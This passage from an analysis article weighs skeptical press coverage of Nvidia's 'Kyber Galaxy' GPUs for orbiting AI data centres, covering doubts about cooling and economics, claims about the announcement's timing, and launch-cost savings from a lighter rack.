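Much of the press coverage was skeptical. Dent (2026) noted in *NVIDIA's 'Kyber Galaxy' GPUs are designed for Elon Musk's orbiting AI data centers* that experts doubt the plan. TechSpot reported warnings that data centers in space are still years away because of unclear economics and the risks from radiation, debris and heat. Those warnings may be compatible with a launch in 2027, since a single test satellite is far from a working business.

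Tangermann questioned whether the cooling would work in practice and called the financial case "anybody's guess". He also suggested that Nvidia had timed the announcement to distract investors from a roughly 30% fall in its share price over six months and from its chief executive's testimony to Congress. The timing is weak evidence for this, because companies plan conferences like GTC months ahead and Nvidia had already announced the satellite in August. Nvidia may well have welcomed the attention, but that doesn't affect whether the machine will work.

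Cost is the more serious objection. Musk answered it in the release by predicting that "the most economically compelling place to put compute will be space". Nvidia argues more modestly that orbit is a way to add capacity without the power and cooling that a site on Earth requires. It gives no price for Kyber Galaxy and doesn't compare its cost with that of a ground rack.

The new design removes 1,300 kg from the computer, which reduces the launch cost per satellite by about $4.4 million at the Falcon 9 list price, or $260,000 at $200 per kg. It doesn't make the chips cheaper, and a special version of the rack could cost more to build than the standard one, at least at first. Musk's August plan to use the new design on the ground as well would let SpaceX spread the development cost over far more machines. But if the smaller rack turns out cheaper to build, data centers on Earth will get the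 same saving.
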